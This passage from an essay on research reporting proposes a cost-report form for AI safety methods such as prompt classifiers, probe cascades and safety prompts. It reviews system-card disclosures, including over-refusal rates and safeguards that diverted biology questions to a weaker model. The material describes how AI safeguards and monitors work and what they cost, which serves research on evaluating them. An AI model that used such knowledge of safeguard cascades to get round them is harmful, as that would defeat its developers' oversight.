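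It is harder to establish whether the checklist changed what authors report. Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand, and found higher reporting rates for eight of ten items. But authors were now grading themselves, which they tend to do generously. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code, and the share fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked. The hardware answers look generous too, since over half were yes, yet Chen and colleagues found an identifiable GPU model in only about 30% of papers from the same group of conferences in 2020. Some of the other papers may have described different hardware. Reporting also stopped rising after the first conference. The study by Magnusson and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a rule changes behaviour, though 77% of reviewers found the answers somewhat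 or very useful.

Authors can also answer yes without thinking. The 664 submissions with yes marked for every item had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors marked yes just to get past the form. That would be harder if the form required numbers.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, September 2026) reviews ways to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Rollouts, the answers that a model writes for scoring, take between half and over 90% of the time of a training step. A method can save time by producing the same rollouts faster or by needing fewer of them. Of the 80 methods compared, 67 had figures for only one of these, so a reader can't tell whether a method that speeds up each step also needs more steps.

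Gholipour and colleagues propose that every efficiency claim should come with eight facts:

- the baseline system, its version and whether anyone tuned it
- the phase measured, such as rollouts alone or the whole training step
- the unit of throughput
- whether the headline figure is a maximum, a mean or a median
- the hardware
- the workload, including how much answer lengths vary
- which kind of saving the authors measured
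- the evidence that quality held up, and whether the comparison was at equal training progress, equal cost or equal time

In their own data, a system called DORA was 8.2 times as fast as its baseline at producing rollouts but only 2.12 times as fast over the whole process, so a reported speedup is ambiguous unless the paper states what was timed. A safety paper creates the same ambiguity if it times a classifier without stating how long the full answer takes. The list is too new for anyone to know whether researchers will follow it.

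### A one-page report for safety methods

Unlike these lists, the form below would let a developer work out how much a safety method adds to the cost of serving a model. Each cost is a difference from the unprotected model, as in the guardrail review by Wang and colleagues.

| Entry | Decision it informs | Can an academic group fill it in cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Added training FLOPs | Whether training pays off at the expected number of queries | Yes, by calculation |
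| Added inference FLOPs per input token, per output token and per query | How much serving costs will rise on the developer's own traffic | Yes, from model sizes and token counts |
| Median and 95th-percentile latency at a stated load | Which products can use the method | Partly, with simulated requests to a small model |
| Throughput and memory | How many GPUs to buy, and whether a guard can share them | Yes, on one GPU |
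| Capability delta with an interval | Whether to accept the loss or run a larger test | Yes, from answers already collected |
| Over-refusal | Whether to launch the method for all users or only some | Only for large effects |
| Largest model tested, and expected scaling | Whether to rely on the figures or pay for a pilot | Yes, unless it means testing a larger model |
| Access and engineering needed | Whether the developer can use the method at all, and who would build it | Yes |
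| Best simple baseline at equal cost | Whether something simpler would do | Partly, because it adds another round of tests |

For reinforcement learning, the training entry has to include the rollouts. Suppose the model generates each token once, a judge of the same size reads it, and the model then trains on it. That takes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the usual training formula, which counts only the 6, misses 40% of the compute.

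The inference entry has three parts because a single percentage is valid only for the mix of prompts and answers in the paper. A developer can put its own traffic into this formula:

extra work per query = a × input tokens + b × output tokens + c

One unit is the work that the guarded model does on one token. A classifier that is a tenth the size of the model and reads only prompts adds 0.1 units per prompt token (a = 0.1). A method that adds 200 tokens to every answer adds 200 units per answer (c = 200). Authors already know these numbers and can state them in one line.

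Latency figures should come with the number of simultaneous requests, the hardware, and whether the answer has to wait for the check. Authors should also state which entries in the cost report they expect to change on a larger model, and in which direction. This takes no extra work, and others can later test these predictions.

In the entry on access, authors should report what FLOP counts leave out. This includes whether the method needs the model's weights, its internal states or only its text, and what a developer has to redo for each new model, such as training an activation probe and testing it with attacks.

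The last entry is there because simple measures can work surprisingly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Without one, the model gave a harmful response to 5.33% of plainly harmful requests. With the system prompt from the Claude.ai website, this fell to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. The instructions need no training and add little computation if the developer caches them. These requests were not jailbreaks, so a system prompt may be much less effective against a determined attacker. Still, if a paper compares its method only with an undefended model, a few paragraphs of instructions may achieve the same gain.

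Gholipour and colleagues suggest comparing a method that selects some queries for special treatment with a control that selects the same number at random. If a cascade sends 5% of traffic to a compute-intensive classifier, the comparison shows how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right 5%.

### Three methods and two developers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers test three methods on the same 500 attacks, 200 of which succeed against the unprotected model.

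- With extra samples, the model writes three answers instead of one, and a probe picks the safest.
- With a prompt classifier, a separate model a tenth the size of the guarded model reads each prompt before the guarded model answers.
- With a safety paragraph, the model learns to write 200 tokens of safety reasoning before every answer.

| Method | Attacks that still succeed | Work per input token (a) | Work per output token (b) | Work per query (c) |
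|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra samples | 23 (4.6%) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt classifier | 25 (5.0%) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety paragraph | 27 (5.4%) | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Extra samples would rank first on safety alone, although a difference of four attacks in 500 is well within chance. Suppose the three methods also affect capability and over-refusal equally, so that they differ only in compute and delay.

One developer summarises legal documents overnight, when nobody is waiting for the answer. Its average query has 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Another developer runs a voice assistant with 300 input tokens and 80 output tokens per query, and it allows at most one second of added delay before the reply begins. Both models generate 100 tokens per second.

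| Method | Extra compute, documents | Extra compute, voice | Added delay, voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra samples | 4.9% | 42% | 0.8 seconds |
| Prompt classifier | 9.8% | 7.9% | 0.05 seconds |
| Safety paragraph | 1.0% | 53% | 2 seconds |

For the documents, the classifier adds compute equivalent to 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000 tokens, or 9.8% of the 20,500 tokens that the guarded model processes anyway. The model processes the prompt once for all three samples, so only the two additional answers add compute. They delay the voice assistant because it can't start speaking until all three answers are complete.

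The document company should prefer the safety paragraph, then extra samples, then the classifier. The voice company should prefer the classifier, with extra samples a distant second, and it has to rule out the safety paragraph because of the delay. The method with the best safety score is not the first choice for either company.

The voice company also needs the 95th percentile latency. If one reply in ten is 150 tokens long, extra samples delay those replies by 1.5 seconds. The 95th percentile would then exceed the limit even though the average meets it, leaving the classifier as the only method.

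FLOPs alone can mislead the document company, because writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one. If it takes five times as much, the safety paragraph adds 4.4% to the company's GPU time, the classifier adds 8.9% and extra samples add 22%, which reverses the FLOP ranking of the last two. A developer can estimate its own ratio if the paper reports throughput separately for reading and writing.

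Training compute can also change which method is the better choice. Suppose the guarded model has 100 billion parameters, and both the safety paragraph and the classifier need training on 100 million tokens. Training the large model takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and training the classifier takes a tenth of that. The safety paragraph uses 3.6 × 10¹⁴ fewer FLOPs per document than the classifier, so it makes up for its extra training compute after 150,000 documents. A company that processes 10,000 documents a day reaches that number in 15 days. One that processes 100 a day would need about four years, and it would probably have replaced the model by then.

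### Burden, gaming and false precision

A form with nine entries is more work for a small research group than for a company, but five of the entries need only arithmetic, a description or answers the group has already collected. Simulating traffic is also quick. A GPU that writes 32 answers every 12.5 seconds needs about six and a half minutes for 1,000 answers, 50 of which will lie beyond the 95th percentile. The baseline takes the most work, especially if the researchers have to design new attacks against it. Authors should be free to write "not measured", which is more useful to a reader than a careless yes. Magnusson and colleagues also recommend accepting checklists, appendices and code a week after the main deadline, which would help groups with few staff.

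Authors could still choose a weak baseline. Gholipour and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as a public framework but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its authors had built. They propose naming the baseline's version, stating whether anyone tuned it, and adding a common reference system if the baseline is specialised. For safety methods, benchmark organisers could fix two references, such as a published system prompt and a standard open classifier. Authors can also make a method's overhead look small by choosing favourable traffic, such as by testing a prompt classifier on short prompts. Reporting the work per token guards against this, because developers can apply that figure to their own traffic.

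The form could also make rough estimates look exact. A figure of 4.9% depends on the 2-FLOP rule, average lengths and perfect sharing of the prompt. Authors should round their figures and mark each as measured, calculated or guessed. A developer can then check whether a plausible error would change its choice. In the example, the classifier would still use the least compute for the voice assistant even if it needed five times as much as stated. For the documents, a twofold error would bring extra samples level with the classifier, so that company should run its own test before choosing.

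### What developers disclose themselves

Academic researchers might object to estimating serving costs when the companies that know them publish so few. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published compute overheads for some safeguards, but mostly in blog posts and research papers about particular systems. The natural place for these figures would be the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its safety and abilities.

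Anthropic's September 2026 card could have been an unusually good source because it covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, but stricter safeguards on biology and hacking. Any difference between their scores should therefore come from the safeguards or from chance.

The summary table gives separate scores for only one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks for an agent that works through a command line. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors were independent, chance could explain a gap of up to 4.4 to 5.5 points, which makes the 5.1-point loss borderline. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so Anthropic could have resolved this by reporting a paired confidence interval for the difference.

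Anthropic's over-refusal figures leave out any refusals caused by the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes, because it ran the tests without them. In these tests, the model refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that its hacking classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests. These classifiers form a cascade that starts with an activation probe, but the card's description of it doesn't include the share of traffic passed to later stages, the compute used or the delay added. Anthropic reports what customers pay, such as $3.53 per task on one coding test, but not how much of this goes to safeguards.

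Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from the previous month, has a similar gap. It says the company launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this because better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update then cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the post doesn't give the rate before or after. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback of any kind. Without knowing how many fallbacks in the other sessions concerned biology, a customer can't work out the biology fallback rate from the 85% cut.

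Outsiders measured very different effects from the safeguards depending on the test. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted responses to an older model, for an overall rate of 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. The article argues that neither kind of score is satisfactory, because a score without the safeguards describes a model that the public can't use, and a score with them goes out of date whenever the company adjusts them.

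Publishing both scores, with the date and version of the safeguards, would answer much of this complaint. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had already proposed such a comparison for dangerous abilities. They argue that companies should test what a model can do before adding safeguards and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests afterwards. Their review of company reports found that OpenAI had published both results for o1, while Google had tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused.

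An experiment on chemistry questions shows the value of testing both what a model knows and whether it complies with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally knowledgeable, with 70–75% of answers correct. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%, so a test of knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

Bowen and colleagues don't ask for cost figures, but a company that followed their proposal would already have versions of the model with and without its safeguards. It could run its ordinary tests of usefulness, over-refusal, compute and delay on both versions and report the differences. To get the version without classifiers or other safeguards outside the model, the company only has to switch them off.

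A developer may have no version of the model without safety training to compare against. Companies often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that these companies would have to build a separate model that never refuses. That model might differ from the released one in other ways, making it hard to attribute a small capability loss to safety training. Building it also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have a model without safeguards.

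Companies may also want to keep their exact costs secret, as Anthropic did for several methods in its early work on cascades. For dangerous abilities, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model has crossed a given threshold and share the details confidentially with a government institute. Companies could report costs in a similar way. For example, a company could publish only whether its safeguards add less than 1%, 1–10% or more than 10% to the compute for serving a model, and let the institute check the exact figure.
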